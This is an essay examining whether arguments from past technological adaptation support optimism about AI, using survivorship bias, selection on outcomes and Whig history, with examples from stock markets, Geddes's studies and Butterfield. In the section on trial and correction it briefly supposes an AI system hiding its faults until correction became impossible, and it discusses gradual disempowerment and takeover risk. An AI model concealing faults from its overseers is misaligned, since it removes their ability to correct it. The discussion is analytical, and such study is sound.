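# Survivorship bias and Whig history in arguments from past technological adaptation

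## The argument from past adaptation and the charges against it

The adaptation argument is that because societies adjusted to past disruptive technologies, they will probably adjust to artificial intelligence (AI) too. The usual examples are printing, steam power, electricity and nuclear weapons. People make the argument in opinion columns, academic papers and podcasts, often in response to the worry that humans will gradually lose influence over their own societies. Critics answer that the examples come mainly from the countries, groups and decades in which adaptation succeeded, and that a fuller record would look worse.

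Part of that criticism concerns survivorship bias, which means studying only the cases that survived a selection process as if they were the whole population. A surgeon who judges an operation by asking the patients who return for a check-up leaves out those who died. Another part concerns Whig history, which tells the past as progress towards the present and judges it by the present's standards. In a Whig telling, people who resisted a machine that later spread were mistaken, even if the machine harmed them.

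Both criticisms apply to the choice of a reference class, the set of past cases used to estimate a probability for a new one. Someone who groups AI with printing, the telegraph and radio will reach a less alarming estimate than someone who groups it with gunpowder and the atomic bomb, and the cases themselves don't determine which grouping is right.

### The argument in premises

Speakers rarely set the argument out in full. Written as premises and a conclusion, it runs roughly like this:

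1. Printing, steam, electricity, nuclear weapons and similar technologies severely disrupted the societies they reached.
2. Those societies adjusted.
3. These cases fairly represent what happens when a disruptive technology reaches a society.
4. AI resembles the earlier technologies in whatever made adjustment possible.
5. Therefore, societies will probably adjust to AI.

The conclusion is only probable, so one counterexample does not refute it. Its strength depends on how far premises 3 and 4 hold. Most critics dispute premise 4, arguing that AI is different because it takes over thinking as well as physical work. Survivorship bias is a problem for premise 3, which people seldom state. Whig history is more of a problem for premise 2, because it affects what a writer counts as adjustment.

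### Three meanings of "adjusted"

The second premise can mean that past fears were exaggerated, that past institutions adjusted, or that people ended up better off. Writers often switch between these claims, though each needs different evidence.

Dossier's *The AI Moral Panic Will Pass, Just Like All The Other Ones* presents nine technology scares as exaggerated, from Socrates' worry that writing would weaken memory, through the 1890s belief that cycling caused a disfiguring "bicycle face", to fears about the internet. (The investor Marc Andreessen and the computer scientist Yann LeCun have offered similar lists.) Such a list is some evidence of how often alarmed people are wrong, but every technology on it became ordinary, and none is a weapon. The article also treats the fears about television and social media as settled, which many people would dispute.

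The institutional claim is about laws, agencies and professions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a paper on routes to catastrophe, fairly presents the objection that aviation, nuclear energy, medicine, finance and industrial engineering all developed standards, regulators and procedures for managing hazards. The paper replies that this history shows improvement is possible, but not that safeguards will be adequate in any particular deployment. Institutions can improve and still fall behind. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor add that AI will spread slowly enough for institutions to keep up. It also matters that these industries learned much from accidents, such as air crashes, that the wider society survived.

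Another version of the argument holds that technology improves people's lives. In November 2026 the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, published Schlott (2026), *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary*, whose full title adds that history "reminds us that tech makes lives better, not worse". In *Free AI* (2026), a PJ Media column against slowing AI down, the policy writer Adam Thierer calls technology "a friend of humanity" and expects the same of AI if governments allow it.

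Han (2026), in *AI Civilization and the Transformation of Work*, makes the academic case, and calls economic history "a powerful antidote to technological determinism". Han says that factories displaced farm labour on a huge scale and then created work for machine operators, engineers, managers and railway workers, and that computers later displaced typists and telephone operators while software and IT services grew in their place. These claims concern jobs and living standards. They do not cover who governs or whether ordinary people had any say in the change, so even if they are all true, they do not address the worry about lost influence.

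Dossier combines all three claims when it says that our species tends to "worry loudly, adapt quietly, and end up considerably better off". The Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machinery in the 1810s, show why the claims should be assessed separately. Transformer's *History suggests the AI backlash will fail* tells their story. It supports the welfare claim, since industrialisation eventually brought longer lives and higher living standards, but it counts against the claim that fears are exaggerated. Transformer describes the three or so decades before the 1840s as part of "Engels' pause", a period when productivity and profits rose while wages and living standards did not, so a Luddite had good reason to expect machines to make his own life worse. As for institutional adjustment, the government first sent around 12,000 soldiers to the Midlands and the north, and Parliament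 made machine-breaking a capital offence.

Transformer's own thesis is a different one, that workers have very rarely blocked a new technology for good. That is probably right, but a technology can spread despite resistance and do either great good or great harm, so the failure of backlashes is not evidence that anybody adapted well. The article is more cautious here than its headline, and allows that under AI the gap between displacement and compensation could be longer, more severe and perhaps impossible to bridge.

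### The argument among people who debate AI risk

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) offers a way to see which of these premises people dispute. The study used an ensemble of language models to extract arguments about AI risk from nearly 500 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, a long-form interview show, released between April 2018 and March 2026. The models broke each argument into a chain of premises and sorted the premises into facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and values. This produced 1,943 conclusions, 76% of which rested on at least one premise the speaker left unstated.

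The adaptation argument appears mostly in the debate about jobs. Eight speakers, in ten chains, reasoned that past technologies destroyed some jobs and created others, and that AI will follow the same pattern, so we should not expect mass unemployment. Five speakers, in five more chains, made an institutional argument that education and retraining got workers through earlier technological revolutions and can do so again.

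The pessimists mostly did not dispute this history. Koçak and colleagues paired optimistic with pessimistic chains and looked for the root disagreements, those that would remain if the others were settled. In the jobs debate, 47.8% of the root disagreements were about forecasts and only 7.5% were about facts, a category that includes claims about the past, although about a third of all the premises were factual. Two of the pessimists accepted premises 2 and 3 but rejected premise 4. They assumed that earlier technologies had created more jobs than they destroyed, but denied that AI would do the same. One speaker did challenge the record, arguing that in weak labour markets such as trucking, new technology has historically deskilled workers and pushed down wages.

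The historical premise met more direct resistance on existential risk. LeCun argued that throughout history countermeasures have followed technological breakthroughs, in a game of cat and mouse. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy held that existential risks allow no second chance, unlike cybersecurity, where people can recover from mistakes. The study traces their disagreement partly to whether the pattern of countermeasures applies to unrecoverable risks. LeCun's examples could hardly settle that question, because they come from cases where people recovered from their failures.

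These counts come from the guests of a single podcast, and they measure how often an argument came up there, not how good it is. If these guests are at all typical, people argue a lot about whether AI breaks the historical pattern and little about how anyone established that pattern.

### Gradual disempowerment

Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces people in them step by step. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with the more familiar scenario in which AI systems seize control suddenly. It requires only that firms, governments and audiences keep choosing the more competitive AI alternative, even if AI systems never plot together. People influence the economy, culture and the state partly on purpose, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly without noticing, because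 economies need workers and states need taxpayers and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI weakens both kinds of influence and that losses in one area spread to the others, as when companies that profit from replacing staff use the money to shape policy and public opinion. They think the loss could become permanent and could plausibly end in human extinction. They also raise the obvious objection: "Hasn't technological disruption usually improved aggregate human welfare?" They don't dispute that record, but they argue that institutions have served people because they needed them.

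So Kulveit and colleagues, like most of the podcast pessimists, challenge premise 4. But their account also shows how little the welfare claim would prove, since a survey of living standards could count what they call relative disempowerment as successful adaptation. In that outcome, people stay wealthy, and perhaps grow wealthier, but lose their influence over economic decisions. The paper's historical parallel for culture is the many Indigenous cultures in North America that are in some ways more vibrant than ever, with new tools for making and sharing traditional art, yet remain marginal within modern states.

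Some reasons for doubting gradual disempowerment do not depend on the history of adaptation. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. Someone who rejects that assumption can dismiss the scenarios, and criticism of the historical record does not affect this objection.

### Four charges against the record

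Critics of the record make four charges:

1. The argument samples the wrong countries: Britain, the first industrial nation, appears in nearly every telling, while the Indigenous nations that industrial states subdued in North America appear in hardly any.
2. It leaves out displaced groups, meaning people who lost their living, land or standing to a technology whatever happened to their country, such as the croppers of Yorkshire, skilled cloth workers whose trade the machines destroyed.
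3. It chooses a kind end date: an observer of English workers who stops the clock in 1840 finds a generation that had gained little from the machines, and one who stops it in 1900 finds their much richer grandchildren.
4. It counts close escapes as successes: the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 goes down as proof that societies can live with nuclear weapons, though it could have ended in nuclear war.

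The charge about countries most weakens the institutional and welfare claims. If only states that survived could supply examples, it is no surprise that every state in the examples survived. The charge does less damage to the claim about exaggerated fears, which is about the accuracy of warnings. Still, an article about unfounded panics is unlikely to mention a people whose warnings came true and who then lost their independence.

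Defenders of the adaptation argument reply that they claimed societies adjusted, not that everyone did, and that a few thousand displaced croppers do not outweigh a nation. This is a reasonable answer about Britain but a weaker one about AI, because the scenario in dispute is one where AI displaces people from nearly every role at once. If that happened, the croppers' experience might be a better guide than the country's. The reply also depends on how loss is measured. Brookings' *We should all be Luddites* (2025) argues that the Luddites' actual concern was the consolidation of control and the effect of technology on people, and wage data cannot show whether they were right about control.

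The charge about end dates can also apply to the critics who make it, since any end date is a choice. A critic who always stops in the worst decade is no fairer than an enthusiast who always stops in the present. Still, the charge does establish that "they adjusted" means little unless we know by when and for whom. Past recoveries that took two generations also offer no comfort if a future loss is irreversible, as Kulveit and colleagues fear.

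Close escapes are the hardest evidence to weigh, because a society can survive a series of them through either resilience or luck. Two of the podcast speakers argued that humanity's repeated close escapes from destruction have made it more innovative and resilient. That may be true of some of them, but showing it requires evidence that people changed something after each escape and that the change lowered the danger.

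If all four charges held, premise 3 would fail, premise 2 would need heavy qualification, and the adaptation argument would lose most of its force. But a sample skewed towards successes is no evidence that societies usually fail to adapt, so anyone who thinks AI will disempower humanity would still have to argue for it. The missing cases might be mostly successes that nobody found worth retelling, or failures caused mainly by disease or conquest rather than by the new technology.

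That argument also generalises from history. Kulveit and colleagues hold that even the most abhorrent regimes of the past depended on people, and that this dependence left people some influence and eventually brought down systems that failed to meet basic needs. This claim needs a fair sample of past cases as much as the optimists' does.

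## What survivorship does to an estimate

If the cases behind the adaptation argument are not a fair sample, a short formula gives the size of the error. Let p be the share of transitions in which the society really did adjust. Suppose a success enters the written record with probability a, and a failure with probability b. The success rate that a reader finds in the record is then

recorded success rate = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

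The numerator counts recorded successes, and the denominator counts all recorded cases. If p = 0.5, a = 0.9 and b = 0.1, then 50 out of 100 transitions succeed and 45 of those enter the record, along with 5 of the 50 failures. A reader who finds 45 successes in 50 cases will conclude that societies adjust 90% of the time, when the true rate is 50%. The estimate is wrong even though every case in the record is accurate.

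The formula is easier to use with odds. The recorded odds of success equal the true odds multiplied by a/b, so only the ratio of the two probabilities matters. A record that has lost nine tenths of both its successes and its failures is smaller but not biased. The calculation also works in reverse. Anyone who finds a 90% success rate in the record and suspects that the true rate is 50% has to believe that successes were nine times as likely as failures to be written down, which is a claim about historians and archives that people can check.

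### Ten successes in a row

Lists of past adaptations usually contain no failures. Suppose a list contains ten successes, and we want to know whether societies adapt 90% of the time or 50% of the time. If the cases were not selected for success, ten successes in a row are (0.9/0.5)¹⁰, or about 357, times as probable at the 90% rate as at the 50% rate, which is strong evidence for the higher rate.

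If failures enter the record a tenth as often as successes, a recorded case is a success with probability 0.989 when the true rate is 90%, and 0.909 when it is 50%. These probabilities are so close that ten recorded successes favour the 90% rate by only about 2.3 to 1. It would take about 70 to favour it as strongly as ten did before. If failures never enter the record, every recorded case is a success whatever the true rate, so a list of any length favours neither hypothesis.

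A more familiar way of reasoning from an unbroken run is the rule of succession, which the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised in the eighteenth century. After s successes in n trials, it puts the chance of success next time at (s + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes in ten trials give 11/12, or about 92%. The rule assumes that every success rate from 0 to 1 was equally likely at the outset, that the trials are independent and share the same success rate, and that the observer has seen all of them. If failures enter the record only a tenth as often as successes, and the other assumptions hold, the same ten cases give about 73%. If failures never enter the record, the estimate stays at 50%, its value before any cases were observed.

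The past cases are also probably not independent. Steam engines, railways and the telegraph reached many of the same countries within about a century, under similar governments. Ten cases from Britain and the United States may provide only as much evidence as two or three independent ones.

### A measured case: stock markets

Nobody has measured a and b for technological transitions. Financial economists have measured something close to them for stock markets, because they once made the same mistake. For decades they estimated the long-run return on shares using data from the United States, which had one of the most successful economies of the century.

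Jorion and Goetzmann (1999), in *Global Stock Markets in the Twentieth Century*, gathered share prices for 39 markets going back to the 1920s. Between 1921 and 1996, American shares rose by 4.3% a year after inflation, the highest rate of any country. The median for the other countries was 0.8%. These figures exclude dividends. Over 75 years, a dollar compounds to about $23.50 at the first rate and about $1.80 at the second.

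That gap has two sources. One is the choice of the winner as the example, and the other is the absence of markets that closed for good. NBER's *A Century of Global Stock Markets* (1997), a digest of an earlier version of the study from the National Bureau of Economic Research, helps to separate them. It reports three versions of a world index for 1921 to 1995:

- Counting each market only since its last interruption, the index returned 5.35% a year.
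- Adding the available data from markets that later failed brought it down to 4.86%.
- Assuming that a market lost half its value when it failed brought it down to 4.74%.

Including the extinct markets lowered the world figure by about 0.6 of a percentage point. In the same version of the study, the United States was more than three points ahead of the median country, so choosing the best performer biased the estimate far more than leaving out the extinct markets. The 50% loss assumed for those markets is a guess, though, and it understates the loss wherever a government expropriated shareholders outright. The gaps in the data weren't random, since markets that became extinct had fallen by 27% in the year before the break, against 16% for those that later recovered.

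If technology follows the same pattern, relying on Britain may mislead more because Britain did unusually well than because the argument leaves out destroyed societies. Adding those societies would then correct only part of the error, and the argument would also need to include countries with ordinary outcomes.

Averages also hide the risk of a very bad outcome. *Stocks for the long run?* (Anarkulova, Cederburg and O’Doherty, 2022) covers 39 developed countries between 1841 and 2019, about 2,700 years of returns in all. Anarkulova and her colleagues included the wars, hyperinflations, revolutions and exchange closures that earlier researchers had often dropped. They also added each country when its economy would have counted as developed at the time, so that later success could not determine which countries were included. They simulated 30-year investments by drawing repeatedly from the historical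 returns.

Anarkulova and colleagues estimated a 12.1% chance that an investor would lose money after inflation over 30 years. The American data alone gave 1.2%. By the formula above, a filter that let through gains about eleven times as often as losses would produce that difference. They also compared the American estimate with what happened in Japan, which had the world's largest stock market at the end of 1989. Over the next 30 years, investors there lost 21% after inflation. An estimate from American history alone would have put the probability of a result that bad at 0.5%.

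Part of the problem was that a century contains only about three separate 30-year periods, so there were few independent trials. Transitions that take two generations have the same problem. But investors still come out ahead about 88% of the time in the corrected estimate. Removing a severe bias changed a near-certain gain into a likely one with a serious risk of loss, and the same could prove true of technological adaptation.

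### The lists of Andreessen and LeCun

In June 2023 Marc Andreessen published the essay *Why AI Will Save the World* on the website of his venture capital firm, a16z. He wrote that every important new technology has set off a moral panic, and gave electric lighting, cars, radio and the internet as examples. He also claimed that every major new technology has led to more jobs at higher wages. Later that month, in a public debate in Toronto on whether AI threatens human existence, Yann LeCun cited Socrates' objection to writing, the Catholic Church's hostility to the printing press, and the old belief that passengers couldn't breathe on a train moving at 50 kilometres an hour.

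Critics who allege survivorship bias reconstruct the argument from past adaptation in three steps: people usually overestimate the risks of new technologies, AI is a new technology, and so people are probably overestimating the risks of AI. The first step is supported by a list of technologies that all turned out to be safe. The list omits passenger airships, food additives that caused cancer, and pesticides that poisoned people, because the warnings about them were right. On this view, the list can establish only that people overestimate the risks of technologies that turn out to be safe. Whether AI will be one of those technologies is the question in dispute.

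In an interview with The Hub (2023) recorded before the debate, LeCun said that engineers in the 1950s had seriously considered nuclear-powered cars and rockets, and that these projects stopped because they were too dangerous. He meant this as reassurance that people abandon technologies they can't make safe. But the example also shows how a dangerous technology drops out of the sample, since nobody today cites nuclear cars as something earlier generations worried about needlessly.

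Pessimists Archive, the collection of old newspaper clippings that both men recommended, is also selective. It describes its subject as "the history of technophobia and moral panics", and its supporters say they back it to defend technological progress. It reprints an endorsement from the computer scientist Andrew Ng, who praises it for documenting "the alarm over many beneficial innovations". If an innovation has to prove beneficial before its critics go into the collection, then b is close to zero. Such a collection isn't dishonest, and it does prove that confident, educated people have made foolish predictions about machines, but it can't be used to estimate how often alarm is foolish.

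A collector with other interests would gather examples that support a different lesson. *Techno-Optimism Archive* (Łukasik, 2026) collects press examples of the opposite habit of promising that a new technology would cure some large social, political or economic problem. A reader who knew only that archive might conclude that inventors always exaggerate.

Counting cases regardless of their content gives a less tidy picture. Al Jazeera's *150 عاما على "ألو" الأولى* reports that the writer Andrew Heisel went through more than 40,000 newspaper items from the telephone's first three decades and found no sign of a panic, even though faulty wiring sometimes electrocuted people who picked up the receiver. This evidence covers only one technology, mostly in one country's press, but it contradicts Andreessen's claim that every technology that matters has set off a panic. The telephone is also a success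 that a list of panics would leave out.

A list can also go wrong by counting a failure as a success. In *The Doomers Were Right*, the blogger algon33 reviews the usual examples and finds that many of the warnings came true. Machines put textile workers out of work, coffee houses led to revolutions, and people who had books stopped memorising epic poems. algon33 accepts that these innovations were worth it on balance, but says the people who issued the warnings might not agree. These cases are all in the record and the dispute is over how to label them, so better archives would not settle it.

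The charge is correct about the lists, but it weakens each man's case less than it may seem to. Andreessen concedes that many new technologies have led to bad outcomes, and that a panic does not prove there is nothing to fear. He dismisses extinction mainly because he thinks AI isn't alive and so has no goals. LeCun told The Hub that his main point would be that making AI safe is an engineering problem, like making turbojets safe. Neither claim depends on examples like Socrates. The accusation of circularity is also too strong as a general rule, because the reasoning is circular only when failures have no chance of appearing. If failures are less likely to appear but still can, a list of successes is evidence, though much weaker evidence than its length suggests.

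### The reply from trial and correction

Defenders of the optimistic record would do better to point out that its technologies were unsafe when they arrived than to add more examples. There were many more ways to build an engine badly than to build it well, and engines repeatedly set vehicles on fire before engineers added firewalls and suppression systems, which even combat aircraft carry despite the extra weight. On this account, people made cars and aeroplanes safer by building them, watching them fail and changing the design, so these are not a lucky subset of harmless inventions. People could do the same with AI, they can argue.

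This reply is stronger because it offers a cause. If trial and correction made past technologies safe, the forecast for AI depends more on whether trial and correction will work again than on how anyone chose the examples. The evidence also includes many failures, since the method depends on accident reports. The reply also explains why critics have trouble sorting technologies into safe and unsafe, because the same technology can be deadly in one decade and routine a few decades later.

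But this reply adds a condition that the list never mentioned. Someone has to notice the failure, survive it and still have the power to change the design. A fire that destroys a city meets that condition, because people elsewhere can study what happened and rebuild. An AI system that hid its faults until correction was impossible would not meet it, as defenders who make this reply tend to concede. Gradual disempowerment would make the condition harder to meet for a different reason, since the loss would come through thousands of reasonable-looking decisions, with no obvious failure to investigate.

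The reply also has some survivorship bias. Engineers tell the story of the jet engine because the corrections worked. Airships also went through decades of redesign, but passenger services ended anyway. Estimating how often trial and correction succeeds would require a list of technologies drawn up before anyone knew which ones engineers would fix.

### Showing the filter

Critics who allege survivorship bias need to name some missing cases or describe how cases got lost, because failures might be missing from any record. For example, CFA Institute's *What Price Risk?* recounts that critics accused *Triumph of the Optimists*, a standard history of investment returns, of including only markets that had done reasonably well. They could name markets it had left out, such as Russia, which went bust, and Austria, which did poorly after the war. The book's coverage has since widened.

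For technology, the filter could easily favor failures instead. Disasters get inquiries, memorials and films. The Chernobyl explosion, the birth defects caused by the drug thalidomide and the burning of the airship Hindenburg are better known than most successful inventions, while a new machine that works may leave little more than a patent and some invoices. Suppose societies adjust 90% of the time, but a failure is nine times as likely as a success to enter the record. The formula then gives a recorded success rate of 50%, and a historian who trusted the record would greatly underestimate how often societies adjust.

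The direction of the bias probably depends on the kind of failure. A spectacular accident in a rich country with newspapers is much more likely to enter the historical record than the disappearance of a village trade over thirty years, or the fate of a people without written records whose neighbours acquired guns first. A disaster that left no observers would never appear in any history, however likely it had once been. When failures are well documented but a writer omits them, the error is in how the writer chose the cases, a problem political scientists have studied in their own work.

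## Choosing historical cases by their outcome

Political scientists call this error selection on the dependent variable. The dependent variable is the outcome a researcher wants to explain, such as a revolution or fast economic growth, and the researcher selects on it by studying only cases where it occurred. In *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (1990), the political scientist Barbara Geddes explains that someone who studies only fast-growing countries learns what they have in common, but to explain their growth he also has to check that slow-growing countries lack it.

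### Labour repression and growth

Scholars trying to explain why a few developing countries had grown so quickly usually studied Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico. All five governments had kept organised labour weak or under control, so many scholars concluded that repressing labour helps growth. One plausible reason was that foreign investors and export industries want a cheap and disciplined workforce.

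Geddes scored each country's repression of labour from 1 to 4. A score of 1 meant free unions and legal, reasonably frequent strikes, while 4 meant banned or wholly controlled unions or very severe violence against workers. She compared the scores with growth in national product per person between 1960 and 1982. Among the five countries that scholars favoured as cases, she found no relation between repression and growth. All five were fairly repressive and had grown, and scholars had taken repression to be a cause of the growth.

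In her next sample, of seven East Asian countries, repression and growth rose together, which seemed to support the theory. R² was 0.56, meaning the repression score accounted for 56% of the variation in growth. Her widest sample included Taiwan and every developing country in the World Bank's data, except for rich oil exporters, communist states, countries with long civil wars and those with fewer than a million people. Once slow-growing countries were included, the relation disappeared. The slope was slightly negative and R² fell to 0.07.

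Some of the theories applied only after a country had reached a certain stage of industrialisation, so Geddes also tested the countries at least as advanced as South Korea. Her critics Collier and Mahoney put the number of these countries at 21 in *Insights and Pitfalls* (1996), and Geddes's working paper (1990) reports an R² of 0.01 for them. She did not claim to have refuted the theory, since a test with only two variables can miss a relation that other variables are hiding.

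The East Asian sample most resembles the usual histories of technology. A regional specialist might choose those seven countries out of familiarity, without looking at growth rates, and still in effect be choosing them by outcome, because East Asian countries grew by an average of 5.2% a year, against 2.2% in Latin America and 1.0% in Africa. A writer who takes every example of adaptation from Western Europe and North America, because those are the histories he knows, has the same problem.

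Random sampling does not always prevent selection bias. Geddes imagines a sixteenth-century military innovation, where states that failed to adopt it lost their wars and were absorbed by other states. Even a complete list of eighteenth-century states would then include only adopters, so nobody could learn from it how much the innovation had mattered.

### Why keeping only high outcomes flattens a relation

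A different error arises when a researcher compares successful cases with one another. The table shows how well nine hypothetical societies adjust to the same new machine. Three have little schooling, three have a moderate amount and three have a lot. Within each group, one society has bad luck, one has ordinary luck and one has good luck.

| Schooling | Bad luck | Ordinary luck | Good luck | Average of all | Average of scores of 6 or more |
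|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Middling | 4 | 6 | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| High | 6 | 8 | 10 | 8 | 8 |

Each step up in schooling adds two points to a society's score, but a historian who studies only the societies that scored 6 or more will find that it adds one. The only poorly schooled society left in his sample is one whose good luck raised its score, so he underestimates the effect of schooling. Choosing cases by their level of schooling would not create this bias, because the scores could still vary freely. If he left out all the poorly schooled societies, for example, the averages of the other two groups would still differ by two points.

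Collier and Mahoney show the same effect in a larger invented data set. When they keep only cases scoring at least 120 on an outcome scale that runs to 200, the slope falls from 0.77 to 0.18. *Designing Social Inquiry* (King, Keohane and Verba 1994), a widely taught book on research methods, suggests that such estimates are too low on average and so give a lower bound for the true effect.

If histories of technology follow this pattern, comparing only successful countries will make schools, factory laws and poor relief look less important than they were. Adjustment would then seem more automatic than it was, and a reader might conclude that societies can do without such institutions next time.

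This flattening can't explain what Geddes found. In her data, the relation between repression and growth was stronger among the fast-growing East Asian countries than in the wider samples, the opposite of what selection bias should produce. Collier and Mahoney suspect that repression had different effects in different kinds of country. They also object that the sample of 21 seems to leave out Thailand, Indonesia and the Philippines, although the theory she was testing covered poorer countries that industrialised through exports. In Chile, Argentina and Uruguay, they argue, strong labour movements had contributed to economic crises, which then brought both repression and slow growth. With the missing countries added and these crises taken into account, they would expect a substantial positive relation.

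They call the result ambiguous, which seems fair. But they agree with Geddes that a theory of fast growth must also be tested on slow-growing countries, so the dispute is about which ones to include and how to score them.

### Revolutions in Latin America

Geddes next criticized a more careful work, *States and Social Revolutions* (1979), in which the sociologist Theda Skocpol explained the French, Russian and Chinese revolutions by a chain of events. A foreign military threat pushes officials into reforms, a landed upper class with its own wealth and a share of power resists the reforms, the elite splits, and peasants in self-governing villages rebel. Skocpol also looked at countries that had no revolution, such as Prussia and Japan, but only to test the later links in the chain. She had no contrasting cases for her claim that foreign threats start the chain.

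Geddes tested that claim on nine Spanish-American countries which, in her judgement, had the kind of upper class and villages the theory requires. She counted a country as threatened if it lost a war and was also invaded or lost territory, and she allowed twenty years for a revolution to follow. Seven such defeats led to no revolution. Only Bolivia fitted the theory, with a defeat in 1935 and a revolution in 1952. Mexico in 1910 and Nicaragua in 1979 had revolutions without a recent defeat.

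Collier and Mahoney reply that Skocpol had limited her theory to wealthy, politically ambitious agrarian states that had never been colonies, and had expressly excluded Mexico and Bolivia. Geddes added cases from outside that limit without arguing that the limit was wrong. Defenders of the adaptation argument could similarly reply that they mean only industrial states with working governments. That limit is legitimate if they state it before anyone points to the failures and can explain why the causes differ elsewhere. It would leave them with fewer cases, and they would need a reason to think that a society transformed by AI still falls within it.

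Geddes's counts are also weaker evidence against Skocpol if she meant only that threats make revolution more likely. One of the eight defeats led to revolution. The nine countries' histories since independence contain very roughly 70 twenty-year periods. The other two revolutions fell in the 60 or so periods without a defeat, a rate of about one in thirty. On those figures, a defeat made revolution about four times as likely, even though most defeats did not lead to one. Three revolutions are far too few to establish that, but they don't refute it either.

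Geddes's last example of selecting on the outcome concerns the end date of a study. The economist Albert Hirschman studied inflation in Chile up to 1961 and suggested that rival groups might be learning to stop pushing prices up. Inflation had just dropped from 33% in 1959 to 5% and then 10%, but it soon rose again. Collier and Mahoney found that Geddes's quotation from Hirschman leaves out a sentence in which he allowed for the opposite reading. They add that an unlucky end date can cause error in either direction, whereas bias is error in a predictable direction. A writer who deliberately chooses a favorable end date does introduce bias.

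### What cases with the same outcome can test

King and his co-authors make the strongest version of this objection. They hold that "nothing whatsoever can be learned" about the causes of an outcome from cases that all share it, and their advice about such studies is "avoid them!" If they are right, a history of only successful adaptations provides no evidence about why societies adapt.

Collier and Mahoney think this goes too far. The statistical objection to selecting cases by outcome applies to comparisons between cases, so a study that makes no such comparison isn't subject to the distortion in the table above. It can still rule out supposed causes that some of the successes lacked, and it can suggest new explanations. When researchers know little about an outcome, they may learn more from studying one or two cases closely than from a broad survey with poor measurements.

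Collier and Mahoney developed the point with Jason Seawright in 2004. As Seawright recalls, the three described many qualitative comparisons between cases as "intuitive regression", a weaker equivalent of statistical analysis with its own problems. Tracing how a cause worked inside a single case is a different method. A historian who reads ministers' letters and factory inspectors' reports to find out why Parliament passed a law isn't estimating a regression slope and doesn't need a second country for comparison.

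This defends the method but doesn't make the case typical. Collier and Mahoney argue in their 1996 article that analysis within a case cannot overcome selection bias. Close study of Britain may explain very well why Britain adjusted, including the unusual advantages that a statistician would have missed. But that explanation can mislead if the historian presents it as the way societies in general adjust.

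Cases with the same outcome are most useful for testing necessary conditions, which are conditions without which the outcome can't happen. Someone testing the claim that no society adapts without mass schooling should look at societies that adapted, because only those could be counterexamples. One success without mass schooling would refute the claim. A society that had mass schooling and still failed would show only that schooling is not sufficient, meaning that it doesn't guarantee adaptation. Dion makes this argument for selecting cases by outcome in *Evidência e Inferência em Estudos Comparados* (2011), the Portuguese translation of a 1998 article.

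Such a test can need only a few cases. If half of all successful societies had mass schooling for unrelated reasons, the chance that five successes picked at random would all have it is 1 in 32. But if 95% of them had it anyway, ten out of ten would have it about 60% of the time, so that result would tell us very little. Every society that adapted to steam power had roads and taxes, but so did many that failed, so roads and taxes can't explain why some adapted and others didn't.

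The test also assumes that no successes are missing from the historical record. Suppose some societies coped well with new machines through village institutions rather than national schools, but stronger neighbours later absorbed them and historians forgot them. If all the remaining successes had national schools, those schools would look necessary even though they weren't.

### Which failures count

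To find out what is sufficient for adaptation, researchers need to study societies that failed to adapt, but too many cases could count as failures. Medieval Iceland, for example, did not adapt to electricity, but only because electricity never reached it. *The Possibility Principle* (Mahoney and Goertz 2004) proposes including only those negative cases where the outcome was possible, and setting aside the rest as "uninformative and hence irrelevant observations".

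A society should count as a case only if the technology reached it and it had some real chance to respond. A nineteenth-century state with a treasury, an army, foreign advisers and decades of warning would qualify even if it lost its independence. China, which historians often pair with Japan, qualifies. An island people that died mainly of imported disease before it could acquire the new tools probably doesn't. The same rule applies within a country, where a trade whose members had savings and other work nearby could have adjusted, but an isolated village of weavers perhaps could not.

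The word "possible" is imprecise. *Appendix F*, a methods appendix on choosing negative cases, finds the principle most useful for theories that sort cases into types, and less so for theories about probabilities. Adaptation is a matter of probability and degree, so any line between a slim chance and none is partly arbitrary. Hindsight adds to the problem because a state's collapse looks inevitable once it has happened, and an optimist can dismiss each failure as hopeless from the start. Gisselquist, in *Paired Comparison and Theory Development*, notes that scholars quite commonly admit to choosing cases for practical reasons and constructing the comparison afterwards. A fairer procedure would judge each society's chances from what observers knew when the technology arrived, before looking at the outcome.

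There is also a reason not to apply the principle to the adaptation argument as a whole. Mahoney and Goertz designed it for finding causes, and hopeless cases reveal little about what would have helped. But an estimate of how often societies adapt must include the hopeless cases too, unless we already know that our own society isn't one of them. Whether it is one is part of the disagreement about AI.

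Even a perfect study of successful adaptations couldn't give a success rate. Nor could it show what is enough for a society to adapt, because failed societies may have had all the same advantages. It could, however, find conditions that all the successes shared. One may be that rulers and employers needed most of their people, a need that Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken. A single society that adjusted well after that need had gone would be strong evidence against their argument. Any such society would be among the successes, so a study of them could find it.

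## Whig history and the history of technology

Whig history is an error in how historians tell a story, so it can mislead readers even when a historian has studied every society that a new machine reached, including the ones it ruined. The Whigs were the English party that championed Parliament against the Crown, and the Cambridge historian Herbert Butterfield turned their name into a general criticism of his profession.

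### Butterfield's argument

In *The Whig Interpretation of History*, Butterfield (1931) attacked histories in which England advanced steadily towards liberty, with Protestants and Whigs pushing it forward and Catholics and Tories holding it back. In his account, the historian who writes this way begins with something he values today, such as religious freedom, and looks back for people who resemble its modern supporters. He divides the past into people who helped progress and people who hindered it, and selects facts to fit that division. He draws a line through those facts, from Martin Luther through generations of Whigs to modern liberty, then forgets that he drew it and mistakes it for a line of causes. He concludes that history shows progress, although he assumed this when he chose the facts.

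Religious liberty is Butterfield's main example. In the Whig account, Luther's revolt against the Pope led to it. But Luther and Calvin, like the popes, wanted a whole society to live under one true religion, and the conflict between the two sides revived religious hatred and contributed to a century of wars. Toleration came later, partly from rulers such as Elizabeth I and Catherine de' Medici, who put policy before doctrine, and partly from Protestant sects that could not keep persecuting one another forever. People turned to religious liberty because the Reformation had been so disastrous for it. The Whig account has the right beginning and end, but it leaves out the generations who suffered in between and does not mention that the peacemakers had given up Luther's aim of a society with one religion.

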